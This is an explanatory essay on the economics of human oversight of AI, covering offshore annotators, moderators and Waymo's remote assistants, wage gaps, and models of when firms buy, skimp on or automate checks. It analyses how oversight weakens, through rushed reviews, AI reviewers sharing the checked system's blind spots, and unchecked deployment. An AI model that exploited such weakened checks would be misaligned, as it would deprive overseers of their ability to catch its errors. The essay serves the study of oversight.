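# Cheap offshore labour and the affordability of human oversight of AI

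## How human oversight of AI is bought as labour

When a driverless Waymo taxi in an American city meets a situation that is ambiguous to its software, the car sends a question to a pool of human agents, about half of whom work in the Philippines. An agent sends back advice, on average within seconds, and the software follows or rejects it. Waymo described this arrangement in a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, who had asked seven driverless-vehicle companies how they use remote workers.

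Human oversight of AI means that a person checks an AI system and has the power to correct, refuse or stop what it does. This is often hourly work that a company buys through a contractor in a country where wages are lower than at home. Nobody has a reliable count of the people who do it. *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* (Du and Okolo, 2025) cites a World Bank estimate of between 150 and 430 million "data laborers", a range too wide to be of much use. Low wages may be what makes this oversight affordable. If so, anything that raises the workers' pay puts the oversight at risk.

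### Three kinds of work

Annotation is the labelling, ranking or correcting of data that developers use to train or test an AI system, so most of it happens before release. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a study from GIZ, Germany's state-owned development agency, describes a cycle that begins with workers collecting and cleaning text, images, audio and video. Others label the material, for example by drawing boundaries around objects in street scenes for a driving system or marking the sentiment of a sentence for a language model. After training, people grade the model's outputs for accuracy and safety. The cycle then repeats, because the model's performance drifts and it encounters situations that its data did not cover. Annotators' work shapes how the finished system tends to behave, but they cannot stop it from taking a particular action.

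Remote supervision happens while the system is running, and it comes in two forms. In remote assistance, a distant person sends advice to a vehicle or robot, which keeps control of its own movement. In remote driving, the person controls the movement. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* collects answers from seven American driverless-vehicle companies. All but Tesla say they allow only remote assistance. Tesla's operators can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour.

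Content moderation means deciding whether posts, images or videos that users or AI systems have already produced break a platform's rules or the law. Software often makes a first pass. The tools Du and Okolo list are machine-learning classifiers, keyword filters and hashing, which recognises copies of known illegal images. People review much of the rest. Moderators told GIZ's researchers that they had seconds for each item and that their queues often ran to hundreds or thousands of cases a shift.

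The timing of the work affects how its cost grows. Annotation costs depend on how much data a developer wants for training and testing, and moderation costs depend on the volume of posts. For a driverless fleet, the cost depends on how much the cars drive and on the escalation rate, the share of an AI system's actions that go to a person. Together these determine the staffing ratio, the number of overseers on duty for a given number of systems in operation. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for some 3,000 cars in February 2026. A developer can finish annotating a dataset, but moderation and fleet oversight cost money for as long as people use the product.

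### Oversight and operational help

These workers also provide operational help, which is human work that lets an AI product finish its task, whether or not it also checks the system. Some of this work is not oversight. Waymo's agents, for example, look at whether a car is empty and whether it is clean. A taxi business needs to know this, but it doesn't show how well the software drives.

Moderators do a purer form of oversight when they review posts that an automated filter has removed. According to a leaked Facebook document that Du and Okolo cite, the company's algorithms wrongly treated nonviolent Arabic content as "terrorist content" 77% of the time. A moderator who reads and restores such posts is correcting an AI system. A moderator who judges a post that no filter has acted on is checking the user rather than an AI system, though that work may be just as valuable.

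Many jobs combine operational help with oversight. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote agent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. There was no crash. The agent's reply was operational help because it got a stationary car moving again, but it was also the last human check on whether the car could legally move, and that check failed.

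That agent was in Novi, Michigan, so offshoring does not explain the mistake. Markey's office treats the incident as a reason to doubt the companies' assurance that their software would ignore dangerous advice. The doubt is fair, although one incident does not show how often this happens. A more basic problem is that if the software requests help because it cannot tell whether the lights are flashing, it has little basis for rejecting the agent's answer.

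This kind of oversight is narrow. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that the company's agents do not continuously monitor any vehicle but respond when the software requests help. They can therefore catch an error only when the software registers some uncertainty, not when it is confidently wrong. Other employers describe the job more broadly. In May 2026 the outsourcing company TaskUs advertised a job in the United States guiding driverless cars for an unnamed client. The single salary covered duties including "Navigational Assistance", for cars facing blocked streets or narrow lanes, and "Safety Oversight", which meant monitoring the cars' behaviour and intervening to avoid hazards.

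Companies have different reasons to pay for moving stalled taxis and for catching bad decisions. A stalled taxi earns nothing and blocks the road, so the company has a strong reason to pay someone to move it. Catching a bad decision earns no fare, so a company may pay for that only because the law requires it or to avoid lawsuits or bad press. For driverless cars in the United States, the legal reason is weak, since Markey's office found no federal standards governing remote assistance. Concern for reputation is a weak reason too, because all seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote workers step in, which leaves the public little to judge them by.

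Low wages do not guarantee that a firm will buy oversight, even where it is clearly needed. Du and Okolo write that Facebook had millions of users in Afghanistan but hired only a few moderators for the country and removed less than 1% of the hate speech. The moderators' pay is unlikely to have been what stopped Facebook from hiring more.

Jobs that combine operational help with oversight raise a further worry. Waymo told Markey that better software has materially reduced the number of requests per mile, that it expects this to continue, and that staffing will change accordingly. Fewer requests mean the software needs less operational help, but they also reduce any oversight that workers provided while answering them. Whether anything is lost depends on whether the software has become better at finding the answer or only assigns higher confidence to the answers it finds.

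### From the client to the worker

Offshoring means having work done in another country, usually one with lower wages. Outsourcing means hiring a contractor, in any country, that employs the reviewers and bills the AI company or platform for their time. TaskUs's advertisement, for example, was for an outsourced job in the United States. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, neither outsources nor offshores its remote assistance. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that the specialists are employees in Texas and Pennsylvania, eligible for bonuses and equity. Waymo has outsourced remote assistants in the Philippines and is the only one of the seven companies with remote assistants abroad. Annotation is also bought through online labour platforms, where AI companies post tasks and independent contractors around the world are paid for each task they complete.

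Clients offshore work because of the wage gap, the difference in pay for the same work between the client's country and the worker's. GIZ reports that contractors in the United States earned roughly $15 an hour on tasks for ChatGPT, while workers in Kenya earned less than $2 for similar work. However, clients pay the loaded cost of each hour of labour, which includes benefits, management, premises and the contractor's margin as well as the wage.

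OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to produce less toxic text, so it hired Sama, an outsourcing firm based in San Francisco with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India. Sama paid workers in Kenya to label the data. Billy Perrigo's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (TIME, 2023) put their take-home pay at between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. OpenAI's payments also had to cover Sama's supervisors, offices and margin.

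TaskUs is listed, so its accounts show the finances of a company in the middle of such a chain. It had about 65,500 workers in 13 countries at the end of 2025, according to TaskUs's *2025 Annual Report*, and took in $1,183.5 million in service revenue that year. "Trust & Safety", which includes content moderation, brought in 26% of that, and AI services 18%. Providing all its services cost $736 million, according to edgar.tools, a website that presents data from company filings. So of every dollar a client paid, about 62 cents went on delivering the work and 38 cents on administration, other overheads and profit. The 62 cents covers things like new sites and training as well as wages. More than half of TaskUs's revenue comes from customer service, so the split for AI checking could be different.

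The client also has costs beyond the vendor's invoice. Waymo has its agents retrained every six months, randomly tests 45% of them for drugs and alcohol every quarter, and supervises the vendors' supervisors. It has also advertised for a *Global Service Delivery Program Lead*, whose duties include advising on which vendors to take on, expand or drop.

All this padding softens the effect of a pay rise. If wages make up a share *s* of the loaded cost, and wages rise *g*-fold while everything else stays put, the loaded cost is multiplied by

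1 + *s*(*g* − 1).

Suppose wages are half the bill. A fivefold rise in pay then triples the bill, which is a lot, but it is not five times. (If the job moves to the client's country, rents and managers' salaries will probably rise too, and the formula will understate the increase.)

Clients may not bear the full rise in wages at once. TaskUs warns investors that higher employee expenses could reduce its profit margin, which implies that it might not be able to pass them on. Its cost of service rose from 61.9% of revenue in the fourth quarter of 2024 to 63.6% in the fourth quarter of 2025, MarketBeat reported, and the company cited inflation in wages and benefits among the causes. It also cited new sites and a changing mix of business, so wages explain only part of the increase.

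Long chains also make checking harder. Du and Okolo mention Kenyan labellers on a platform called Remotasks who did not know that it belonged to Scale AI, which supplies data to the big technology companies. At GIZ's consultation on Africa, participants described annotation tasks that arrived with no explanation of what the dataset was for. Workers in that position can still apply a rule to an image correctly, but it is much harder for them to notice that the rule is wrong for the system, or to know whom to tell.

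### What would happen if the labour cost more

If this labour cost as much per hour as labour in the client's country, would firms still buy the same checking, who would they buy it from, and how good would it be?

The cost, quantity and quality of oversight can change separately. The cost might rise because workers in the Philippines or Kenya win better pay, in which case experienced people stay in their jobs. It might also rise because of an onshore rule, which legally requires overseers to be located in the country where the system operates. The client's hourly bill could be the same in both cases, but an onshore rule replaces the workforce. Quality is the easiest of the three to lose without anyone noticing. A platform whose moderators already have only seconds per item could review the same number of items on the same budget by giving them even less time for each.

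A firm can cover the higher cost from its own margin or by charging customers more. Six of the seven companies that answered Markey use no remote assistants abroad, so they already pay for this work at home, at least at their present scale. Other kinds of checking may have no fare to cover the expense.

A firm can also respond by checking less, whether by lowering the escalation rate, giving each overseer more systems to look after, or reviewing a sample instead of everything. This is sometimes justified. If a car's software has learned to recognise school buses, for example, overseers should get fewer questions about them. But a reported fall in human checks looks the same whether the firm is economising or its product has improved.

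The firm can also use an AI reviewer, a model that does checking a person used to do. Companies are already developing these for moderation, while wages are low. Du and Okolo see benefits, above all that fewer people would have to look at violent and abusive material, but they expect automated moderation to do badly on mixed languages, on new varieties such as the Kenyan slang Sheng, and on the coded spellings that users invent to get past filters. GIZ argues that people would still be needed to validate even synthetic training data, in which case part of the work would move from moderation back to annotation.

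Finally, the firm can withdraw the product entirely, or only from the countries and languages where checking costs more than the business brings in. This is most likely where the law requires human oversight and profit margins are thin.

These responses leave out moving the work to another low-wage country only because the question is about a hypothetical rise in cost everywhere. A real increase may affect only one country, and a contractor like TaskUs, which has 31 sites, could send the work elsewhere.

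## Economic models of how much checking firms buy

### What a check costs

Four quantities determine what a firm pays for oversight each time its AI system acts:

cost per action = *w* × *r* × *t* / *u*

Human oversight costs *rtw/u* per AI action, where *r* is the share of actions escalated to a reviewer, *t* is the number of hours each review takes, *w* is the loaded cost of an hour of a reviewer's time, and *u* is the share of paid time that reviewers spend reviewing. As an invented example, suppose an AI system escalates 2% of its actions, each review takes three minutes (0.05 hours), and reviewers spend 60% of their paid time reviewing. Oversight then costs one cent per action at $6 an hour and four cents at $24.

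The share of paid time that workers spend busy varies a lot between jobs. Moderators work through a queue of posts that can usually wait, so an employer can keep them busy for almost the whole shift. A stopped self-driving car needs an answer from a remote agent within seconds, and several cars may need help at once, so the company has to pay some agents to sit idle. Remote assistance therefore costs more than the agents' time on calls alone.

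Whether three extra cents matter depends on what the rest of the product costs. Write *s* for oversight's share of a product's total cost (a different share from that of wages in the loaded cost). If the hourly cost of oversight rises *k*-fold and nothing else changes, spending on oversight goes from *s* to *ks*, and the total rises by

*s*(*k* − 1).

If an automated action costs 50 cents, including one cent of oversight, *s* is 2%. Quadrupling the hourly cost of reviewers then raises the total by 6%, to 53 cents. If the action costs only 2.5 cents, including the same one cent of oversight, *s* is 40%, and the same change raises the total by 120%, to 5.5 cents. If revenue exceeds costs by 10%, the firm with the 50-cent action can survive a sixfold rise in the cost of reviewers, while the firm with the 2.5-cent action loses money if that cost rises by more than 25%.

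These figures hold if the whole loaded cost quadruples and the firm keeps buying the same checks. If wages are half of the loaded cost and only wages quadruple, total costs rise by 3% and 60% instead.

### When a check is worth buying

A firm that can easily afford a check may still not want it. If profit is all that matters, it buys the check when

error probability × detection rate × loss > cost of the review.

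The detection rate is the chance that the reviewer catches an error, and the loss is what an uncaught error costs the firm. Say the AI is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer catches 80% of its errors, and each uncaught error costs $50. The check is then worth 1% × 80% × $50, or $0.40. If it takes three minutes, it costs $0.30 with labour at $6 an hour and $1.20 at $24 an hour, so the firm buys it only at the lower price. The break-even price of labour is $8 an hour.

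Improvements in the AI can lead a firm to stop checking, just as higher wages can. If the AI improves until it is wrong only 0.2% of the time, the check is worth $0.08, and the firm won't buy it even with labour at $6 an hour. Labour would have to cost no more than $1.60 an hour, which is about what Sama's Kenyan labellers took home, before any of Sama's overheads.

(The $0.30 assumes a reviewer who is never idle. At 60% busy, the same three minutes cost $0.50, and the firm wouldn't buy the check at $6 either.)

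This overstates how much checking disappears, because a sensible firm applies the rule to each action separately. With the same loss and detection rate, reviewing an action saves money on average if its chance of error is above 0.75% at $6 an hour, or above 3% at $24. A system that errs 0.2% of the time on average may still produce a few actions with a 5% chance of error, which are worth checking at either wage. The escalation rate therefore depends partly on the wage, and at higher wages reviewers see only the more doubtful cases.

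In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) reach a similar policy from a different argument. They find that firms do best to automate the cases where the AI is confident and leave the uncertain ones to people, partly because people put in less effort when they see a confident prediction. This saves human labour, but the saving depends on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy.

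The rule also explains why a pay rise is much less likely to end operational help than oversight. The probability that a stuck taxi needs help is 100%, not 1%. If an agent who spends three minutes on it can free it nine times in ten, and leaving it stuck costs the company $10, those three minutes are worth $9. The company would buy them at $6, $24 or $100 an hour.

### The verification budget

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a comparison of this kind into a model of a whole economy. Firms hand a task to AI when that costs less than a human wage. Whether anyone can afford to check the result is a separate matter, and it depends on the cost of verification:

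*c* = *w* × *T* / *S*

In this formula, *w* is the verifier's wage, *S* is the verifier's stock of experience, and *T* is the feedback delay, the time it takes to learn the true outcome. The delay is milliseconds for an error that stops a program from compiling and years for a venture capital investment. A firm checks the task only if *c* is below its verification budget *B*, the most it is willing to pay for safety on that task. This means *T* must be less than *BS*/*w*. If wages rise fourfold and experience stays the same, the longest delay the firm can afford to cover falls to a quarter of what it was.

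Tasks that are cheap to automate but cost more than *B* to verify fall into what Catalini and colleagues call the "Runaway Risk Zone". In their model, a firm still automates these tasks, because it saves the human wage whether or not anyone checks the AI's work. If verification costs more than the firm itself expects to lose from failures, deploying the AI unchecked is the profitable choice, and others bear whatever harm the firm doesn't pay for.

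In Catalini and colleagues' model, a firm's verification budget depends heavily on its liability for AI failures. The firm picks the budget that minimises its spending on verification plus what it must pay for failures in the AI work it leaves unverified. The best budget rises with liability and with the number of AI agents in use, since more agents mean more exposure. It falls as the AI becomes better aligned with what people want. If no one makes firms pay for failures, budgets shrink to the minimum feasible level.

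Experienced verifiers work faster, but they may be so scarce that their pay rises more than their speed. If speed rises in proportion to experience and pay rises with experience to the power 1.5, someone with twice the experience of a colleague checks twice as fast for 2.8 times the wage, so each check costs about 41% more. Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of experts to shrink, because AI is taking over the routine work through which people become experts, and the corrections that experts make become training data for the systems that replace them. The remaining experts go where failure is expensive, such as healthcare, finance and defence. Elsewhere, firms check a sample of the work or run automated tests.

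The model only partly fits a moderator in Nairobi or a remote agent in the Philippines. In the model, a long feedback delay makes even a quick check expensive, because the verifier is answerable for the outcome throughout the delay. That is reasonable for a fund manager, but a moderator on an hourly wage carries no such liability, and the client pays the same whether a mistake surfaces tomorrow or in three years. Hours worked are a better basis for the cost of offshore review. The model's budget and its argument about liability still apply well. Because the model is theoretical, it can't show how many real tasks are close enough to the threshold that a pay rise would make them too expensive to check.

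Firms can also use an AI reviewer, whose cost falls as computing gets cheaper. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI reviewer built like the system it checks will share that system's blind spots, so that more work counts as verified while more errors get through. They assume, rather than measure, a large penalty for shared errors. A firm may still prefer a poor AI reviewer. Suppose one costs one cent and catches only 20% of the errors in the earlier example. Its review is worth $0.10, for a net gain of $0.09, which is close to the $0.10 net gain from a human reviewer at $6 an hour. If the human reviewer costs $24 an hour, the firm chooses the AI reviewer, and the share of errors caught drops from 80% to 20%.

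### The worker decides how hard to check

A firm buys a reviewer's time, and the reviewer decides how much attention to give. The models so far leave out that decision and use a fixed detection rate for each review. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model the decision in *Delegation and Verification under AI*.

For example, an annotator labelling an image may be shown a label suggested by an AI. The annotator can ignore the suggestion and label the image from scratch, which Huang and colleagues call manual work, accept it without looking (pure delegation), or inspect it and redo the label if it seems wrong (verified delegation). A correct final label benefits the worker, while a wrong label and the effort spent both count against them. Each extra bit of checking effort catches fewer errors than the last and is more tiring.

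The benefit of checking is proportional to the chance that the AI is wrong. As the AI improves, checking eventually stops being worth the effort for a worker who isn't good at spotting errors. For a given level of checking effort, the worker's payoff rises or falls linearly with the share of work handed to the AI, so the best choice is to hand over everything or nothing. A slight change in the AI or in the worker's skill can therefore switch the best choice from one to the other.

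A better AI can therefore make the final result worse. In Huang and colleagues' illustrative settings, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. A fairly efficient worker who is poor at spotting AI errors will do the job by hand, and 75% of the results are right. If the AI's accuracy rises to 70%, the same worker does better by accepting whatever it suggests, since the saved effort outweighs the extra mistakes, and only 70% of the results are right. This happens without any error of judgement, because the employer cares more about accuracy than the worker does.

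Huang and colleagues use one clinician from a set of diagnostic records to show how records can be turned into the model's parameters, not to test the theory. A diagnosis counted as a success only if it matched the experts' on all 14 conditions. The clinician alone succeeded on 44.7% of 38 cases, the AI alone on 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI's output on 39.5%, in about a third less time. By the model's arithmetic, the clinician caught only 9% of the AI's errors, but that figure is very fragile because the gap between 36.8% and 39.5% is a single patient.

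In the model, a worker's effort depends on what they gain from being right and lose from being wrong. A flat hourly wage is the same in both cases, so even quadrupling it doesn't change how hard they check. But if workers who miss errors lose their jobs, higher pay makes them check more carefully because they have more to lose.

Working conditions can matter more than pay. In Huang and colleagues' model, when the worker's time is limited, workers may not have time to check thoroughly, and they shift towards accepting the AI's output or checking it lightly. Moderators with seconds per item are probably in that position. Paying directly for checking shifts workers back towards thorough checking, if the employer can observe it. An employer can record whether a moderator played a video to the end, but recording whether the moderator was paying attention is much harder.

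### Why vigilance gets more expensive

In *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School calculate what it costs a firm to keep reviewers attentive through pay. They find that the better the AI, the more the firm has to pay for each vigilant reviewer. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general result that includes Bastani and Cachon's as a special case.

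Suppose, for example, that the employer can't see effort and can only pay a bonus for each correct final answer. Careful checking catches 80% of the AI's errors and takes effort worth $0.10 per item to the worker. Careless checking takes no effort and catches none. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, careful checking raises the chance of a correct answer from 99% to 99.8%, a gain of 0.8 percentage points. The bonus must therefore be at least $12.50 to make careful checking worth the worker's effort. The employer pays that bonus on nearly every item, because nearly every item is correct even without careful checking.

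When the AI's error rate falls fivefold to 0.2%, care adds only 0.16 percentage points, and the required bonus rises fivefold to $62.50. The value of the check to the firm drops from $0.40 to $0.08, so the return on each dollar of bonus falls 25-fold.

Yin and colleagues show that for any bonus proportional to the number of correct answers, the expected payment must grow at least as fast as 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate. Payments also grow without limit as *p* approaches zero under more elaborate schemes that base pay on results from random spot checks, agreement between reviewers or overall accuracy.

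For the elaborate schemes, Yin and colleagues prove a weaker minimum, which rises only with the logarithm of 1/*p* if workers are indifferent to risk. When errors fall from 1% to 0.1%, this minimum rises by half, while the minimum for a simple bonus rises tenfold. They have therefore proved that vigilance must eventually become unaffordable under these schemes as errors become rarer, but a well-designed scheme might delay that for a long time.

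The proof also requires that pay never falls below zero, so the employer can't fine a worker for a missed error. The closest substitute is dismissal, where the worker loses the difference between this job and their next best option. For an offshore reviewer in a job that pays well by local standards, that loss may be large, and a raise would make it larger. An American hired at the going rate under an onshore rule may have little to lose. If so, raising offshore pay and requiring onshore workers could lead to quite different amounts of care, even at the same hourly cost to the client. This depends on the employer finding out about missed errors, which is hard when errors are rare.

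Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists what a rational manager may do when vigilance costs too much: delay adopting the AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. Cachon's remedies in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* include making inspection quicker and easier. Easier inspection reduces the effort that pay has to compensate, valued here at $0.10, and the required bonus falls in proportion. Lower wages may have a similar effect if workers with fewer good alternatives will accept less money for the same effort. Neither easier inspection nor lower wages changes how the bonus grows as errors become rarer.

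Yin and colleagues propose solving this problem by planting errors. The employer inserts errors into the AI's output on a small random share of items, for which it knows the right answers, and pays the reviewer a bonus for each planted error caught. If 5% of items contain planted errors and a careful reviewer catches 80% of them, the reviewer has a 4% chance per item of earning the bonus, so a bonus of $2.50 covers the $0.10 of effort per item. The average payment stays at $0.10 an item however accurate the AI becomes. In their experiments with simulated reviewers, the method cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by about 80% on survey data and 70% on protein data.

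The obvious weakness is that reviewers may learn to recognise the planted errors. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing genuine past errors, which a reviewer can identify only by doing the check. This suits annotation and moderation but is harder with live cars, although a company could insert recorded scenes between real calls.

These models also assume that reviewers have a realistic idea of how good the AI is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) drops that assumption and examines how misjudging the AI's capability changes workers' effort. It takes experiments to find out whether real people respond to bonuses and rare errors as the equations require.

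### Who bears the loss, and what the law fixes

The rule for buying a check counts only the firm's own loss. Suppose an AI error does $500 of damage to a stranger and the firm ends up paying a tenth of it. The check is worth $4.00 to society as a whole but only $0.40 to the firm. At $24 an hour the review costs $1.20, so the firm skips it, even though its benefit to society exceeds its cost by $2.80. At $6 an hour the review costs $0.30, so the firm buys it, even though it is still liable for only a tenth of the damage. Catalini and colleagues add that one firm's verification also helps others through the tools and precedents it creates, which is a second reason firms buy too little.

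Making firms pay for more of the damage seems a natural way to increase checking, and a liability rule must then determine which firm pays. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) compares liability for the developer and the operator of the AI, and finds that making the operator liable can be desirable only if it induces monitoring. Whether it does depends partly on wages. An operator that is liable for $50 per uncaught error will monitor when wages are $6 an hour but not when they are $24. At $24, liability below $150 per error moves money to the victim without increasing oversight. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* models a manufacturer that chooses how accurate to make the AI and a user who chooses how much effort to put into checking, so a liability rule has to influence both choices.

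Alternatively, the law can require the check. The rule for buying a check then stops mattering, and the firm can only pay the extra *s*(*k* − 1) or withdraw the product. A required check should therefore survive a pay rise better than a voluntary one, at least where *s* is small. The difficulty is in defining what the law requires. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, requires oversight by people who can monitor the system and detect and address anomalies, but it doesn't set a number of minutes per case. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) argues that such rules presuppose reviewers with enough capacity to scrutinise what they approve.

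Naito writes the constraint as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of items, *L* is the time each needs for a proper review, and *C* is the reviewer time available. If 40,000 items need three minutes each, a firm needs 2,000 hours of reviewer time. If it has only 1,000, either half the items get no review or each gets 90 seconds, and in both cases reviewers catch fewer errors. The paper is mostly about volume growing faster than capacity, but raising reviewers' pay on a fixed budget also tightens the constraint, because it reduces *C*.

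Quality can fall even if the firm keeps every reviewer. Say pay rises from $6 to $24 an hour and the firm gives the same staff four times as many items each. Each review then takes 45 seconds and still costs $0.30. Suppose the detection rate drops from 80% to 30%, so reviewers miss 7,000 of every 10,000 AI errors instead of 2,000. The check is now worth $0.15, half of what it costs, so the firm would drop it if it could. If the law requires only that a person review each item, the firm will keep paying for these 45-second reviews and will fully comply with the law.

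Naito cites research that found evidence of this in patent offices. Examiners who are promoted get fewer hours for each application. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. A law that set a minimum detection rate for planted errors would be harder to satisfy with hurried reviews, and it would still let the firm decide how many reviewers to employ and where.

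## Pay records: how large the wage gap is and who captures it

The examples so far used invented figures of $6 an hour for offshore labour and $24 for labour in the client's country. The real gap depends on whether one compares what workers take home or what clients pay. In one well-documented contract for AI work, the client paid six to nine times what the workers took home.

### What a worker's country does to remote pay

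Ordinary online freelancing offers good evidence on how pay for remote work differs between countries. For *The International Price of Remote Work* (2023), Brinatti, Cravino and colleagues collected the profiles of 100,023 freelancers in 183 countries from one of the largest online job platforms, and the job histories of about 30,000 of them. The freelancers include web developers, designers, translators and customer service staff. Each posts an hourly rate in dollars, and employers anywhere can hire them. In 87% of the jobs, the worker and the employer were in different countries.

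In this open market, Indian freelancers earned on average a third of what Americans did. To separate the effect of location from that of skill, Brinatti and colleagues regressed pay on the worker's country, the employer's country, occupation, experience, test scores and client ratings. The worker's country accounted for 31% of the variation in pay, more than all the other factors put together, while the employer's country accounted for almost none. An earlier version under the same title (Brinatti, Cavallo and colleagues, 2021) put the share for the worker's country at over a third.

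Freelancers' pay rises with national income, but less than proportionally. If one country's income per head is 10% higher than another's, its freelancers earn about 2.2% more. At that rate, freelancers in a country with a tenth of America's income per head would earn about 40% less than American freelancers. Remote work therefore narrows the gap between countries considerably but doesn't close it.

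Brinatti and colleagues used exchange rates to test whether freelancers in poorer countries earn less only because they are less productive in ways that test scores and ratings miss. When the Philippine peso rises against the dollar, a local job in Manila pays more in dollars, but a Filipino web developer is no more skilled than before. If skill alone set remote pay, the developer's dollar price should not change. Across 88,399 changes in pay, a 10% rise in the local currency went with a rise of about 2% in dollar pay. Local alternatives therefore do affect what remote workers charge, but the workers still bear most of the currency change and end up with about 8% less in local money.

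Competitors' pay matters much more. When the average pay of a freelancer's competitors rises by 1%, the freelancer's own pay rises by about 0.74%. Filipinos do about 12% of the jobs in the data, so a 10% rise in their pay would raise everyone else's by roughly 0.9%.

Brinatti and colleagues fit these responses to a model with three sensitivities. *θ* measures how strongly the supply of remote workers in a country responds to their pay. *ρ* measures how readily employers switch between countries when relative pay changes, and *η* how far they cut back on a type of work when its price rises everywhere. In the model, the response to local conditions and the response to competitors' pay are

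*θ* / (*ρ* + *θ*) ≈ 0.21 and (*ρ* − *η*) / (*ρ* + *θ*) ≈ 0.74.

Solving the two equations gives *ρ* ≈ 3.7*θ* and *η* ≈ 0.2*θ*. On these estimates, employers are more than ten times as ready to switch country as to buy less of the work. The ratio is uncertain because the estimate of 0.74 has a wide margin of error, and the 2021 version's estimate of 0.56 brings the ratio down to about three. The equations also give only relative sizes, so we can't use them to work out how much less work employers would buy after a general pay rise.

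If wages doubled across the Kenyan economy, the model implies that Kenyan freelancers' dollar pay would rise by only about 15%, other things equal. If a Kenyan law instead doubled the pay of remote workers alone, employers could hire in India or the Philippines, and many probably would. If pay rose in every low-wage country at once, they would have nowhere cheaper to hire. The main doubt is whether AI checking works like freelance web design. Employers can replace a freelancer in an afternoon, but Waymo trains its agents and requires them to hold driving licences, so moving that work takes longer.

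### What overseers earn

Pay records for AI oversight itself are sparse. Journalists and campaigners have gathered most of them, usually from workers at one company at one time. Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines* gives the pay of staff in Manila who remotely take over shop robots in Tokyo when the robots fail. In the US, ZipRecruiter's *Remote Waymo Autonomous Vehicle* gives average pay for a job-board search. That average is a poor guide to what remote assistants earn because the search results include a brand partnerships manager on more than $240,000 a year.

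| Country | Work | Pay | Date | What the figure is | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Annotation: labelling toxic text for OpenAI | $1.32 to $2 an hour | 2021–22 | Take-home pay | TIME |
| Kenya | The same work | $12.50 an hour | 2021–22 | Client's bill | TIME |
| Kenya | Content moderation for Facebook | From $1.50 an hour | Reported February 2022 | Worker's pay, tax unclear | TIME |
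| Colombia | Content moderation for TikTok | From $10 a day | 2022 | Worker's pay, tax unclear | Du and Okolo |
| Philippines | Operating shop robots | $250 to $315 a month | 2025 | Worker's pay, tax unclear | Slashdot |
| India | Freelance work of all kinds | About a third of US pay | Jobs up to 2020 | Price before platform fees | Brinatti and colleagues |
| United States | Annotation: tasks for ChatGPT | About $15 an hour | Published 2026 | Worker's pay, tax unclear | GIZ |
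| United States | Mixed jobs in a search for remote Waymo work | About $22 an hour | June 2026 | Job-board average | ZipRecruiter |

The table is far from complete. It omits Ghana, where contractors employ moderators, because Du and Okolo describe the moderators' working conditions but not their wages. For India, it has only the general freelance figure. There seems to be no public figure for the pay of Waymo's agents in the Philippines, which would be the most useful number. The nearest substitute is the pay of the robot operators, who earn between $1.40 and $1.80 an hour at 176 hours a month.

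The wage gap looks much larger for annotation than for freelancing. The Kenyan labellers took home about 9% to 13% of the American contractors' $15, while Indian freelancers earned a third of American rates. Part of the difference may come from comparing after-tax pay with pay that may be before tax, and from comparing Kenya with India. But freelancers can also set a price directly with foreign clients, whereas labellers employed in Nairobi take what their employer offers. HireTalent.ph (2026), a recruitment site with an interest in promoting Filipino remote staff, cites a survey in which global IT firms offered about $22,000 a year for jobs that paid $14,500 at local companies. The robot operators get no such premium, since their pay is close to Metro Manila's minimum wage, which HireTalent.ph puts at $300 to $350 a month.

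Freelancers' hourly rates also make the job look better paid than it is. Musñgi (2026) reports in *Remote work boom has a catch* that many Filipino remote workers lack the benefits and formal employment records that come with a regular job. An employee with a lower hourly rate but health insurance and paid leave may be better off.

### Where OpenAI's $12.50 went

Sama began work under its contracts with OpenAI in November 2021, delivered the last batch of labels in March 2022, and has since stopped doing this kind of work. The contracts are still useful because TIME obtained both them and the payslips, so the worker's wage and the price charged to OpenAI are known for the same hour of work.

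The contracts set an hourly rate of $12.50. Junior labellers, who made up most of the three teams, earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month, plus a bonus of about $70 for reading explicit material. Working nine-hour shifts, they took home at least $1.32 an hour, or up to $1.44 if they met every target. The senior staff who checked their labels could earn up to $2 an hour. Sama disputed these figures and said that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, but it wouldn't say which jobs paid the top rate.

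Suppose Sama had doubled take-home pay while its other costs and its margin stayed fixed in dollars. The bill would have risen by exactly one old hourly wage:

| Take-home pay per hour | Doubled pay | New bill per hour | Increase in the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.32 | $2.64 | $13.82 | 11% |
| $2.00 | $4.00 | $14.50 | 16% |
| $3.74 (Sama's highest figure) | $7.48 | $16.24 | 30% |

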